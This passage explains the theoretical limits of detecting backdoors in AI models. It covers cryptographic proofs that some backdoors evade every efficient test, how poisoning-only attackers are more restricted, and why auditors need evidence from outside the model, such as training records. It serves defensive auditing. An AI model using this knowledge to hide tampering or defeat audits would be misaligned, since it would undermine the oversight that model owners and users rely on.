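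For more complex functions, limited computation can make defence impossible. Christiano and colleagues considered all logical circuits of reasonable size and assumed that two standard cryptographic tools exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and programs that scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. An attacker can then change the output on a single input so that a defender with unlimited computation would almost always notice, but every fast defender does barely better than chance. No fast method can therefore protect every model that an attacker could build, though the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

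Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model. An auditor who sees only the finished model therefore can't rule out tampering by a sufficiently skilled attacker. If a tenth of all inserted backdoors were of this kind, no number of clean scans could lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor below about 0.1%.

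That limit matters most when the attacker controlled the training or the weights. An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples is more restricted because, as Kaneko points out, poisoning can't insert a trigger condition that no efficient method can learn. To reduce the probability further, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as the training data, the training code and a record of who could change them, or must train a replacement from trusted data.
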